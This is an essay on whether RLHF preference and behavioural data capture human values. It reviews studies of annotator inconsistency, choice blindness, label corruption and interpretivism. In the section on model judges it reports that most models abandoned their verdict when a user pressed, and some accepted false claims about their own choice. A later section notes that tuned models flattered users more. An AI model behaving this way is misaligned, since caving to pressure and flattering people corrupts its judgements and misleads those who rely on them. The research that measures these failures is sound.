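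Both sides of this dispute accept that the observer needs to know what the chooser took the options to be, and that a record of choices does not include this. That is the important point for anyone training a model on choices. An annotator who picks an answer containing an invented citation may care a great deal about accuracy but not have checked. More choices of the same kind, however many, would not distinguish this annotator from one who does not mind false citations. Asking the annotator, or repeating the test with the false citation marked, would often reveal the difference, so developers can usually treat the problem as a limit of current data.

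### Predicting people and understanding them

A company can predict its customers' behaviour very accurately and still misjudge what they want. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2023) describes an imaginary smart pantry that restocks a kitchen according to what its owner eats. The owner cannot resist Doritos, and used to limit the habit by buying only a few small bags. The owner soon eats every bag the pantry orders, so it orders bigger bags, and then more of them. Its predictions are right every time, but the owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to.

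Kleinberg and Mullainathan call this an inversion problem, in which the goal is to infer a mental state that the data do not measure directly. They compare it to sonar. A submarine's instruments record only how long a sound takes to return. The crew can convert that time into a distance because physicists know how temperature, pressure and salinity affect the speed of sound in water. Similarly, a developer who wants to infer preferences from clicks needs a model of how mental states produce clicks. Collecting more clicks improves the prediction of clicks but does not supply that model. This limit is the applied counterpart of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about unknown planners.

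The same problem arises when developers automate expert work. A program trained on radiologists' diagnoses learns what radiologists wrote down, including what they wrote when they were exhausted. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite research suggesting that errors may be up to 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the start. They know of no medical program that allows for this, and say that developers typically don't record how many hours the radiologist had worked. Hospitals could presumably fill this gap in the data from their rotas.

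Kleinberg and Mullainathan use "preferences" to mean what people would choose if they deliberated more. This is a normative assumption, since it favours the self who buys small bags over the self who empties large ones. The owner's behaviour supports it in the pantry's case, though, because buying small bags was also a choice, one the owner made repeatedly and when calm. A pantry that learned from the old shopping receipts as well as the empty packets could have detected the conflict, so the failure is partly due to relying on one kind of behaviour.

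Kleinberg and Mullainathan recommend something similar for social media. Clicking is fairly automatic, while finishing an article or commenting on it takes more thought, so a developer should be suspicious of clicks when they conflict with these more deliberate behaviours. A small survey can then show how each kind of behaviour relates to what people say they want, and the developer can apply the result to millions of users. Even a partial correction can help. People tend to click on whatever a search engine lists first, and researchers measured this habit by tracking eye movements, which allowed engineers to correct for it and improve the rankings. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious system that infers a user's motives from several days of computer use.

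### An experiment on Twitter

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues measured the gap between engagement and stated preference on Twitter (now X). At the time, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would engage with them, for example by replying, retweeting or lingering. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 users in the United States. For each participant, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown, and also gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

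Overall, participants rated the algorithm's tweets only very slightly higher than the most recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the political tweets it picked 0.18 standard deviations lower, and those tweets were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. On politics, then, people's behaviour favoured tweets they said they did not want.

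This only partly undermines the case for behavioural data. Engagement still pointed very slightly in the right direction overall. The chronological feed also came from behaviour, since participants had chosen whom to follow, and following an account is a more considered act than lingering over an angry tweet. The study is also limited because its participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats, and each rated about twenty tweets at a single point in time.

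Milli and colleagues then built a new feed from the twenty or so tweets collected for each participant, using the ten that the participant said they most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. But the drop in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the participant's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common.

An earlier audit of Facebook by Amanda Agan and colleagues, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe, was more encouraging about stated preferences. Facebook's feed ranked posts by friends of a different race or religion lower, although users said they valued those posts just as much. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly deliberate, unlike the biases in the Facebook study. If so, asking people what they want to see will not remove it. Someone can sincerely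 want a feed that flatters their party and also believe that opponents deserve a fair hearing, so even an accurate record of their preference would leave out something they value.

### From a ranking to a reason

A preference ranks options without indicating why. Philosophers therefore call the notion thin, in contrast to thick concepts such as "cruel" or "generous", which both describe and evaluate. In Li's (2026) example from *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, calling something "unkind" instead of merely "bad" conveys what is wrong with it.

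Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences out of judgements like these, sometimes only when a question prompts them. They propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options under several concepts, such as honesty and kindness. The person then weighs these evaluations against each other, as far as they can, to get a ranking that suits the situation, and finally acts on it. Comparison data record the choice made in the last stage but not the reasons for it, which come from the first two.

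Suppose two annotators read a novelist's request for comments on her manuscript. Both prefer an answer that points out a plot hole to one that only praises the book. The first annotator values honesty. The second wants to be kind, and thinks fixing the hole will help the novelist find a publisher. They make the same choices until they get a prompt from a novelist who has finished her last book and has a few weeks to live. The first still wants the answer to mention the hole, but the second no longer does.

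More comparisons could separate these two annotators, so the limit here is the current data. But someone has to think of the second prompt, and nobody without the concepts of honesty and kindness would. Sampling prompts at random might take a very long time to produce one that distinguishes the annotators.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see merit in treating honesty and kindness as features and learning a weight for each in the reward function, but they have two objections. The first is that concepts such as helpfulness are not simple features of a text. To judge whether an answer helps someone, we have to work out what they were trying to do and whether the answer brought them closer to it. This objection is probably weaker against today's reward models, which start out as language models and have learned a good deal about such concepts from text. The second objection is that adding up weighted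 features assumes people can always trade one value against another.

### Why one number is not enough

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democratic country, where they are at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Let A be staying and B be moving, and suppose that the person, Mina, prefers neither. This doesn't mean she is indifferent between them. Let A+ be staying with a small tax refund. Mina prefers A+ to A, since it is the same life with slightly more money. If A and B were exactly equal for her, she would also prefer A+ to B, but she finds A+ and B just as hard to compare as A and B.

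Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument, and it shows why no utility function u can represent Mina's preferences:

1. Mina does not prefer A to B, so u(A) is not greater than u(B).
2. She does not prefer B to A either, so u(B) is not greater than u(A). The two numbers must therefore be equal.
3. She prefers A+ to A, so u(A+) is greater than u(A), and therefore greater than u(B).
4. According to u, then, she prefers A+ to B, which is false.

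A single score per option cannot represent Mina's preferences, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, but two scores per option can. For example, A could score 9 for freedom and 2 for security, A+ could score 9 and 3, and B could score 2 and 9. If Mina prefers one option to another exactly when it is at least as good on both counts and better on at least one, she prefers A+ to A and has no preference between B and either of them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list several formats of this kind that researchers could use in place of a single reward.

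A comparison task can hide the gap between a choice and a preference. Sen notes that people often have to choose before they have made up their minds, and annotators who must click on one of two answers are in this position. Suppose that many people split evenly between A and B and evenly between A+ and B, but choose A+ over A 99% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a single score, can't fit all of these choices, because the even splits imply that the three scores are equal, while the 99% implies that A+ is about 4.6 points ahead of A. If each pair comes up equally often, the best fit predicts that 68% of people will choose B over A, 68% will choose A+ over B, and only 81% will choose A+ over A. The fitted scores therefore imply two mild preferences that don't appear in the choices and greatly understate the preference for A+ over A.

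Mina may instead have a complete ranking that she has not yet worked out, or one that changes, so that she cares more about freedom on some days than on others. Percentages from forced choices cannot rule out either explanation. But experiments do at least suggest that the standard model often fails. Li reports that in two experiments by Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl, about half of the participants made choices that did not fit standard models of rational preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that people have incomplete preferences.

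Developers can avoid both the single score and the forced click. They could let annotators answer "I can't compare these", then improve one option slightly and ask again, which would help distinguish a tie from a gap in the annotator's preferences. A system acting for Mina could still use what it learned to claim the tax refund if she stays, while leaving the decision about moving to her.

### Desires that people look down on

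A ranking of options also leaves out how people judge their own desires. In his 1977 essay *What Is Human Agency?*, the philosopher Charles Taylor distinguished two ways of evaluating one's desires. In weak evaluation, people ask only which desire they would rather satisfy, as when choosing between two holidays. In strong evaluation, they judge the desires themselves as more or less worthy. Someone may want to humiliate a colleague who has embarrassed them, but hold back because they regard the desire as spiteful and beneath them.

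Another person might hold back only because the colleague is popular and revenge would have bad consequences for the person taking it. The two people act the same way and would rank the options the same way, but they value different things. If the second person could take revenge secretly and without consequences, they probably would.

Strong evaluation also fits awkwardly into a sum of rewards. The natural way to model someone who rejects revenge out of self-respect is to give revenge a small positive reward and self-respect a larger one. This treats satisfying the spite as a benefit outweighed by self-respect, but the person would deny that it counts in favour of revenge at all. A modeller could set its reward to zero, but would need to know how the person regards the desire. Behaviour doesn't reliably show this, because people often give in to desires they despise. A Twitter user who reads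 every angry thread to the end, for example, may think less of themselves for it.

Not everyone examines their desires in these terms, and those who do may be flattering themselves. Critics of survey answers would point out that it is easy to profess contempt for spite. Taylor's distinction therefore doesn't justify believing whatever people say about their motives, but it does mean that researchers who never ask about motives will treat the two restrained colleagues as having the same values.

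### What alignment researchers mean by values

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined how often researchers draw these distinctions. They began with four influential papers and found 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. After sorting these by citation count and discarding papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing, they kept 94. Two of five annotators read each paper and answered questions about how it treated values.

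One review covered only papers that treated values as a central concern, yet 79% of them gave no definition or description of values. 82% used preferences to represent values, and 9% used principles. The reviewers classed 66% of the papers as having a thin conception of values and 3% as having a thick one, by which they meant one rooted in a particular social setting.

The sample leans towards preferences because all four of the original papers are about training models on human preferences, and papers that cite them are likely to be about the same topic. The 82% is therefore better evidence about the literature around RLHF than about alignment research as a whole.

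Some of the questions were also hard to answer reliably. Smart and colleagues put average agreement between annotators at around 85%, but the figures they list for the fifteen questions average about 70%. They also report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly.

| Question about the paper | Annotators agreed | Cohen's kappa |
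|---|---|---|
| Are values preferences or principles? | 85.5% | 0.47 |
| Does it define or describe value? | 75.1% | 0.22 |
| Does it recognise one value or many? | 54.0% | 0.22 |
| Is its conception of values thin or thick? | 52.8% | 0.24 |
| Are values static or dynamic? | 51.0% | 0.13 |

The finding about preferences is thus the most secure. The 79% figure is less reliable than it looks, because two people who each answered "no" to 79% of the papers at random would agree about two thirds of the time. The split between thin and thick is less reliable still, since trained readers with a shared set of questions disagreed on nearly half the papers. Smart and colleagues acknowledge that the questions were too nuanced to reduce easily to two or three possible answers, which is itself a small example of how much a thick distinction can lose when people record it as a category.

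### Preferences as a proxy

Many developers would reply that they never equated preferences with values. The paper that introduced InstructGPT, which Smart and colleagues quote, says that its method aligns the model with the preferences of a specific group, mostly its labellers and researchers, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'". Similarly, as Li describes, economists use preference satisfaction as a proxy for welfare because they think people are usually better off when they get what they prefer. A proxy can differ from its target as long as the two rise and fall together in the cases where people use it.

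In some cases, a choice does show what a person values. Drivers know roughly how much a slow road delays them, and they compare time, tolls and distance every day, so it makes sense that Google could improve its suggested routes by learning from their trips. Despite their criticism, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to put their values on one scale. Choosing the clearer of two summaries is probably such a task. They object to extending the method to general-purpose assistants, for which they would prefer norms suited to the assistant's role.

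The proxy is less reliable when people are misinformed, like Sam with the wasabi, or have adapted to having few options. Li cites Sen on the second problem. A worker who could never afford the canteen's fish may have stopped wanting it, and a canteen that plans its menu from past orders will have no reason to make the fish cheaper.

Developers can test a proxy by collecting a better measure from a small sample, as Kleinberg and Mullainathan suggest. Milli and colleagues in effect ran such a test on engagement, which barely passed for tweets in general and failed for political ones. To test whether preferences are a good proxy for values, a developer would have to ask for reasons as well as ratings. In the example of the two annotators and the novelist, the developer would ask each annotator why they chose the critical answer, work out what each reason implies for the dying author, and compare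 that with the reward model's scores.

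## Do people giving feedback have the preferences their answers are taken to show?

Asking annotators for their reasons helps only if they had a preference to explain. People who agree to fill in a form usually answer its questions, so if the canteen asked the office worker to rate its new napkins from 1 to 100, it would get a number. That number could reflect a view the worker already had, one formed while reading the question, or no view at all. A reward model would learn from it in the same way in each case.

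Social scientists questioned whether people's answers reflect real opinions long before anyone trained a language model. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, on several political issues, people's answers to the same question at different times barely correlated. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this research to RLHF, using Converse's term "non-attitude" for an answer from someone who has no opinion. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and survey results can change dramatically when "I don't know" is an option.

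Even people who have something to go on can give inconsistent answers. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described preference reversals, in which people choose one option but assign a higher number to the other when asked to put a figure on each. For example, someone might choose a likely win of £4 over an unlikely win of £16, then put a higher price on the unlikely win. In 1995 Slovic argued that people often have no complete ranking of their options, and instead construct a preference while answering, based on whatever the question draws attention to. For example, people make different choices when told of a "90% survival rate" than when told of a "10% mortality rate", although the odds are the same.

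A constructed preference still carries some information, since it shows what a person cares about when reminded of it. A non-attitude carries none.

### One greeting, three scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both in two public datasets. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains ratings from 1,500 people who talked to 21 language models in late 2023. They rated each answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded a number from 1 to 100 without showing it to them. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) contains 150 requests that a user might make to an AI system. The same 100 people rated every request for harmfulness from 0 to 100.

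Ghafouri and colleagues searched both datasets for pairs of similar items that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, which is roughly one standard deviation of the differences within a person.

| Dataset | Similar pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Share | Median annotator's own share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 | 19.9% | 56.4% |
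| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 | 35.7% | 36.7% |

These rates are hard to interpret. In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues use a much wider pool of PRISM pairs and get a rate of 55%, compared with 20% in the main analysis. Similar items may also deserve different scores. In 71 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, the models' answers were not identical. The PluriHarms pairs all come from seven pairs of requests, and Ghafouri and colleagues judge one request to be more harmful than the other in four of the seven. By the classification in their appendix, the annotator correctly scored the more harmful request more than 15 points higher in 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases.

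The better evidence is 44 PRISM cases in which the same person gave different scores to the same answer, from the same model, to the same prompt. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points. One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases into four categories.

| Category | Cases | Share of the 44 | Example |
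|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 57% | The greeting, rated 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 32% | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | 9% | An answer that only repeated the user's words, rated 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 2% | An answer agreeing that no good person leads an insurrection, rated 63 and 85 |

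The 57% is a share of 44 cases that the researchers had selected for inconsistency, not of all PRISM ratings or even of all repeated ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot estimate how common non-attitudes are, because they did not analyse the repeats on which people gave consistent ratings.

The categories also depend on the researchers' judgement of the content. If they could not think of any preference a person might have about an exchange, they generally called the case a non-attitude. They put all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like in this category, along with seven of the eight involving factual questions, but none of the remaining 18 cases. Ghafouri and colleagues take this pattern as evidence that their categories are meaningful, but their coding rules largely guarantee it. They also accept that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference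 can produce the same scores.

If the labels are right, the pattern is mildly reassuring, because the empty answers are concentrated in small talk, which can teach a reward model little about values anyway. But only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, so the sample provides very little evidence about the judgements that matter most.

Some of the variation in scores may have ordinary explanations. PRISM's opening screen showed answers from up to four models together, and a plain greeting may look worse beside a warmer one, much as Sen's guest treats an apple differently when it is the last. Later screens showed two answers from a single model, and two replies to a greeting could easily be identical. Some of the repeated answers may therefore have appeared on the same screen, where a participant might have scored one lower just to separate them. Kirk and colleagues, who built PRISM,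 concede that rating on a slider is more demanding than making a simple choice and adds noise to each person's ratings.

### Two requests about a reactor

Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms to test whether wording affects people's judgements. They considered three of the seven pairs of requests equivalent in meaning. Across these pairs, 16.7% of annotators' paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise its output while suppressing automatic shutdown.

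| Equivalent pair | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording | Annotators who differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in software | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding reactor safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

On the software pair, many individuals changed their scores a lot, but in both directions, so the averages barely moved. On the reactor pair, the average fell by 15 points. This could be a framing effect, if the mention of alarms frightened people, or it could be a sensible reading, since a plant operator might well want to maximise output. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and it is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether the annotators were wrong to disagree.

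### Are steadier raters really harsher?

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. Because PluriHarms has no repeated items, they measured inconsistency by grouping the requests into themes, such as child harm and privacy, and calculating the variance of each annotator's scores within each theme. They divided this by the variance expected in a random set of the same annotator's scores. Annotators with below-median ratios, the more consistent ones by this measure, gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the rest. The correlation between an annotator's ratio and average harm score was −0.65.

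To count flipped verdicts, they repeatedly drew five annotators and recorded whether the majority put a request on the harmful side of 50. Drawing only from the half with lower ratios changed the verdict on 17 requests, and drawing only from the half with higher ratios changed it on 11. Since 17 out of 150 is 11.3% and the combined 28 out of 150 is 18.7%, the headline figure seems to be the sum of the results from two opposite filters, unless the analysis covered fewer requests. Li and colleagues also deliberately filled PluriHarms with borderline requests, whose verdicts flip easily, so removing a random half of the annotators would probably flip some of them too.

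The ratio does not measure whether people would give the same answer twice. Requests within a theme differ in severity, so an annotator who carefully scores the mild ones low and the serious ones high will have a higher ratio than one who scores them all 80.

A ceiling effect could also make strict annotators look steady, because scores can't go above 100. Suppose a strict annotator would score every request 30 points higher than a lenient one if the scale allowed it. Every request that the lenient annotator scores at 70 or above would then get 100 from the strict one.

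| | Scores on a grave theme | Ratio | Scores on a mild theme | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict annotator | 85, 95, 100, 100, 100 | 0.07 | 35, 45, 55, 65, 75 | 0.42 |
| Lenient annotator | 55, 65, 75, 85, 95 | 0.27 | 5, 15, 25, 35, 45 | 0.27 |

The strict annotator looks about four times as steady on the grave theme, although the two annotators differ only in severity. On the mild theme the strict annotator looks less steady, because the ceiling also shrinks the overall variance, which is the denominator of the steadiness measure. A ceiling could therefore produce the reported correlation if scores on enough themes bunch near the top of the scale, but not if the effects on grave and mild themes cancel out. Researchers could check this by repeating the analysis on themes where even strict annotators give scores well below 100.

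Even if the correlation survived that check, it would not show that the stricter annotators were right. Filtering out the others requires a normative assumption that people who vary more within a theme are making mistakes.

### Swapping the answer after the choice

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested annotators with a trick from psychology. In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of faces, then secretly handed them the one they had rejected. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and often gave detailed reasons for choices they had not made. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

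Wu recruited 50 people online and gave each of them 20 pairs of AI answers to compare. After some of the choices, participants saw only the answer they had selected on a new page and were asked to justify their choice. On four trials per person, the page showed the rejected answer instead, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one". Participants objected on 18 of the 200 swapped trials, so 91% of the swaps went undetected. Thirty-nine of the 50 participants detected none of their four swaps.

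One participant had chosen an answer linking the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Only 21% of the justifications drew on the swapped answer. Another 35.5% were too vague to match to either answer, and 34.5% fitted the answer the participant had originally chosen, not the one on the screen. Many participants apparently remembered something of their choice without noticing the swap, or noticed it and did not say so. Nine people objected to none of their swaps but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Language models did most of the coding of these justifications, with some manual checks.

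The experiment does not establish Wu's claim that people who notice a swap but stay silent produce "the same corrupted training signal" as people who notice nothing. Participants clicked on an answer before the justification page appeared, and the swap did not change that choice. An ordinary annotation platform would have stored the original choice and not swapped anything.

Failing to notice a swap also does not show that the original choice was arbitrary. Suppose the canteen gives the office worker minestrone instead of lentil soup, and the worker eats it without comment. The worker may have been distracted, trusted the cook, or liked both soups, and still have had a good reason for ordering lentil. To find out whether an annotator's choice was arbitrary, a researcher would have to offer the same choice again. The swaps cast more doubt on written justifications than on the choices themselves,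 since people can evidently explain choices they did not make.

Wu's participants agreed with the labels already in the dataset on only 56.1% of comparisons, when chance agreement would be 50%. The participants may have had firm preferences that differed from those of the original annotators, or neither group may have cared much. Nobody asked the same person twice, so we can't tell from this figure which explanation is right.

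### Would model judges do better?

Developers often use language models in place of human annotators, so Wu ran a similar test on fifteen models from 2024 and 2025. Each model chose between two answers and gave its reasons, and the next message calmly stated that it had chosen the other answer. Nine models almost always corrected the mistake, accepting the false choice at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time.

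This test was easier than the human one because the model's first reply stayed in the conversation. When Wu asked for a choice without reasons in the first reply, four models accepted the false choice significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. But six models still corrected the false choice nearly every time.

Explicit pressure was much more effective. When the user correctly stated the model's choice but called the other answer much better and suggested reconsidering, the median model switched 91.4% of the time. A developer who uses such a model as a judge to avoid human inconsistency may get labels that depend on which answer the user appears to prefer. Current models may behave differently on both tests.

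### How much damage would bad labels do?

Wu also trained small reward models on about 160,000 comparisons after reversing some of the labels. He measured the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, and the models' accuracy, which is how often the chosen answer scored higher. The average gap halved when he reversed 16% of the labels for one model and 33% for the other. In the first model, reversing 30% of the labels reduced accuracy by only 4.5 percentage points. Wu concludes that a developer who monitors accuracy could miss serious corruption.

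The Bradley–Terry model explains why accuracy holds up. Suppose answer A scores one point more than B, so that annotators choose A 73% of the time. If a developer randomly reverses 20% of the labels, the share choosing A becomes

0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.27 ≈ 0.64

A share of 64% corresponds to a gap of about 0.57, so the gap shrinks considerably, but A still ranks higher. With enough data, random reversals don't change which answer ranks higher unless they reach 50%, at which point the labels contain no information. But the smaller gap makes a reward model trained on limited data more likely to get the order wrong.

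Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, had each reward model pick the best, and used a model trained on clean labels to judge the picks. Selecting answers this way helped less as the share of reversed labels grew, and with half the labels reversed it was no better than picking at random. But the scores the corrupted models gave their own picks still rose as they had more answers to choose from, so a developer who looked only at those scores would see apparent progress.

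Errors did the most harm on close calls. Reversing the 30% of labels with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it largely intact. Annotators are probably least reliable on close calls too. However, Wu reversed every label in that group, whereas an annotator with no preference would match about half of the original labels by chance. The experiment also doesn't measure how many labels are bad in practice.

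### What noise models and averaging can absorb

Defenders of RLHF can reply that their models already allow for inconsistency. In a random-utility model, the value a person places on each option varies from one occasion to the next, and the Boltzmann formula is one version of this idea. An annotator who picks A in 75% of contexts then has a weak preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reading for many constructed preferences, but they object that random-utility models do not distinguish a person torn between two good considerations from a person who has no view.

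For some purposes, it does not matter whether an annotator is torn or indifferent. If an annotator chooses each of two greetings equally often, equal scores are reasonable in either case. The distinction matters more when a developer wants to tailor a model to each user or decide which questions deserve more thought. An hour's discussion might help someone who is torn over euthanasia reach a settled view, but a choice between greetings does not warrant that much time.

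Averaging over many raters also reduces some errors. If each person's score is off by about 20 points in a random direction, the average of 100 people's scores will be off by only about 2. In PluriHarms, the two averages for the software pair were nearly equal despite large swings in individual scores. But averaging can't remove an error that people share. If the wording of the reactor requests misled people, adding more annotators would only give a more precise measurement of the wording's effect. RLHF datasets also often have just one label per comparison, so any averaging has to happen across different prompts.

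There is also good evidence that ratings contain something lasting. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 of the original PRISM participants back two years later to compare four models without knowing which was which. Two of these were copies of a small language model fine-tuned on the old PRISM ratings, one using everyone's ratings and the other tailored to each participant's own. After one response from each model, participants chose the individually tuned version 31.8% of the time, the version tuned on everyone's ratings 28.5%, and the untuned original 22.0%. Training on the old ratings should not have helped if they were mere noise.

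The preference that lasted was partly for longer answers. The tuned models wrote more, and every extra 100 characters in the first response multiplied the odds of winning by 1.57. After the researchers allowed for length, the individually tuned model kept a significant advantage, but much of the other tuned model's advantage disappeared. Tuning also made the models flatter more, which participants rewarded. A preference can therefore be stable over two years and still be a poor guide to what people value.

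PluriHarms offers similar evidence about individuals. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a person's scores for 100 requests and asked it to predict that person's scores for the other 50. Its predictions were off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 25.4 when it used all annotators' average scores. So people's scores must have some personal pattern, though part of it may just be that some people use the top of the scale more than others.

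Some critics attribute the inconsistencies to inattention, a natural explanation for a score of 91 for an answer that merely repeats the question. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies vary with wording and content and persist among annotators who pass attention checks. This counts against carelessness as the whole explanation, but people can pass an attention check and still hurry when rating a greeting. Developers can reduce inattention with better pay or shorter sessions, but neither would give annotators a preference about "Hello" if they had none.

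### Repeat, reword, reorder

Developers could learn much more about these cases by checking whether annotators' preferences change when they see the same item again later, when the item is reworded, or when the two answers swap positions. Ghafouri and colleagues associate changes after repetition with non-attitudes, changes after rewording with constructed preferences, and changes after swapping with a tendency to settle for whatever is easiest. The checks are more informative together, because someone with no opinion is likely to fail all three.

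| Explanation | Same item again | Same meaning, new wording | Positions swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled preference | Same answer | Same answer | Same answer |
| Constructed preference | Often the same answer | Answer changes as the wording draws attention to different things | Answer may change with whichever option comes first |
| Non-attitude | No pattern | No pattern | No pattern, or always the same side |
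| Inattention | No pattern, even on easy items | No pattern, even on easy items | No pattern, or always the same side, even on easy items |

Easy items, such as a correct answer beside gibberish, help distinguish between the last two explanations. Someone who always gets these right but scores greetings inconsistently probably has no view about greetings. A "no preference" option would also help, because people would not have to invent a preference.

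Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 annotation job would add only $250. They recommend putting at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, so that people don't just remember their first answer. They also recommend 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, which is harder to achieve. PRISM participants gave an average of about 46 ratings each, so repeating 5% of them would give two or three repeats per person. That would be enough to estimate how consistent the group is, but not to identify which annotators are unreliable.

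The PRISM-X experiment comes close to some of these checks. Participants rated and ranked the same four conversations, and the two methods picked the same favourite 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The disagreements resemble Lichtenstein and Slovic's reversals, although some may be slips or near-ties. The researchers also randomised the models' positions on the screen. Participants ranked the model in the last position first 28.6% of the time, compared with 25% expected if position had no effect, so position mattered only slightly.

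They also showed participants their own 2023 statements about how AI should behave, and 92% agreed that the statements still reflected their preferences. This is weaker evidence of stable preferences than it looks, because Wu's participants readily endorsed choices they had never made. A stricter test would ask people to write a new statement before seeing the old one.

Passing every check would show that an annotator is consistent, but not that the score measures what the developer intended. For example, an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "long" would pass every check.

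How to treat an answer that fails to show a preference depends on why it fails. If the annotator was careless, the limit is in the current data, and asking again under better conditions may reveal a preference. If the annotator never had a preference, the limit is one of principle for that person and item, because there was nothing to uncover, though further questions might create a preference. In that case the developer can leave the item out and lose nothing. A preference constructed while answering is harder to handle, because the annotator may sincerely give a different answer to each wording. The developer then has to decide which wording presents the question fairly, and cannot do so from the answers alone.

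## Why do interpretive social scientists say that behaviour is not raw data?

To decide which wording of a question is fair, a developer has to ask what each wording meant to the people who answered it. Interpretivists hold that we can likewise identify and explain any human action only through its meaning to the people involved, so a record of what someone did already contains an interpretation.

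The idea grew out of nineteenth-century arguments about whether history could be a science. In 1858 the German historian Gustav Droysen wrote that the natural sciences explain while the human sciences understand, and the philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey built a theory of the human sciences on this contrast. For example, an astronomer explains an eclipse by showing that it follows from general laws, while a historian understands a treaty by working out what the people who signed it were trying to do.

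The sociologist Max Weber made this kind of understanding, *Verstehen* in German, central to his subject. He counted behaviour as action only if the person attached a meaning to it. An accidental collision between two cyclists is a mere event, but swerving to avoid it or swearing afterwards is an action. Weber also noted that we can often see what someone is doing without knowing why. A man chopping wood may be earning a wage, stocking his own fireplace or working off his anger. Weber expected sociologists to check even plausible interpretations against observed regularities.

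### A wink and a click

Geertz (1973), in *Thick Description*, borrowed the best-known example of the problem from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Two boys rapidly contract their right eyelids. One has a twitch, and the other is winking at a friend. A third boy imitates the wink to make fun of it, and a fourth might practise the imitation alone in front of a mirror. A camera would record the same movement each time. Ryle called "rapidly contracting his right eyelid" a thin description. A thick description also includes what the boy is trying to do, which depends on a shared code in which a wink is a signal.

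Geertz, an anthropologist, added a real case from his field notes. In 1912, robbers attacked a trader named Cohen in the highlands of Morocco. A local trade pact entitled him to several times the value of the stolen goods, and the robbers' tribe let him pick out five hundred of its sheep as compensation. French soldiers heard him driving the sheep home and imprisoned him as a spy for the rebels. Both sides saw the same flock and knew about the pact, but the French, who had officially abolished it, could not believe that Cohen had collected compensation under it. Geertz concluded that what anthropologists call their data are "our own constructions of other people's constructions" of what is going on.

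An annotator's click on "response A" can be as ambiguous as the contraction of an eyelid.

| What the boy does | What an annotator might do with the same click |
|---|---|
| Twitches | Clicks A by accident |
| Winks | Judges A to be the better answer |
| Pretends to wink, to mislead onlookers | Picks the answer that a quality checker would probably pick, to look careful |
| Parodies a wink | Follows a guideline to the letter to show how silly it is |
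| Rehearses the parody | Tries out the buttons on a practice item |

Recording the click in more detail might expose an accidental click, for example if the annotator barely had time to read the answers. But it would not distinguish a sincere judgement from a careful imitation of one. If developers had only a record of the movements, they could not make that distinction even in principle. In practice, the limit is largely one of current data, because developers can also keep the instructions, label practice items and ask annotators what they thought they were doing.

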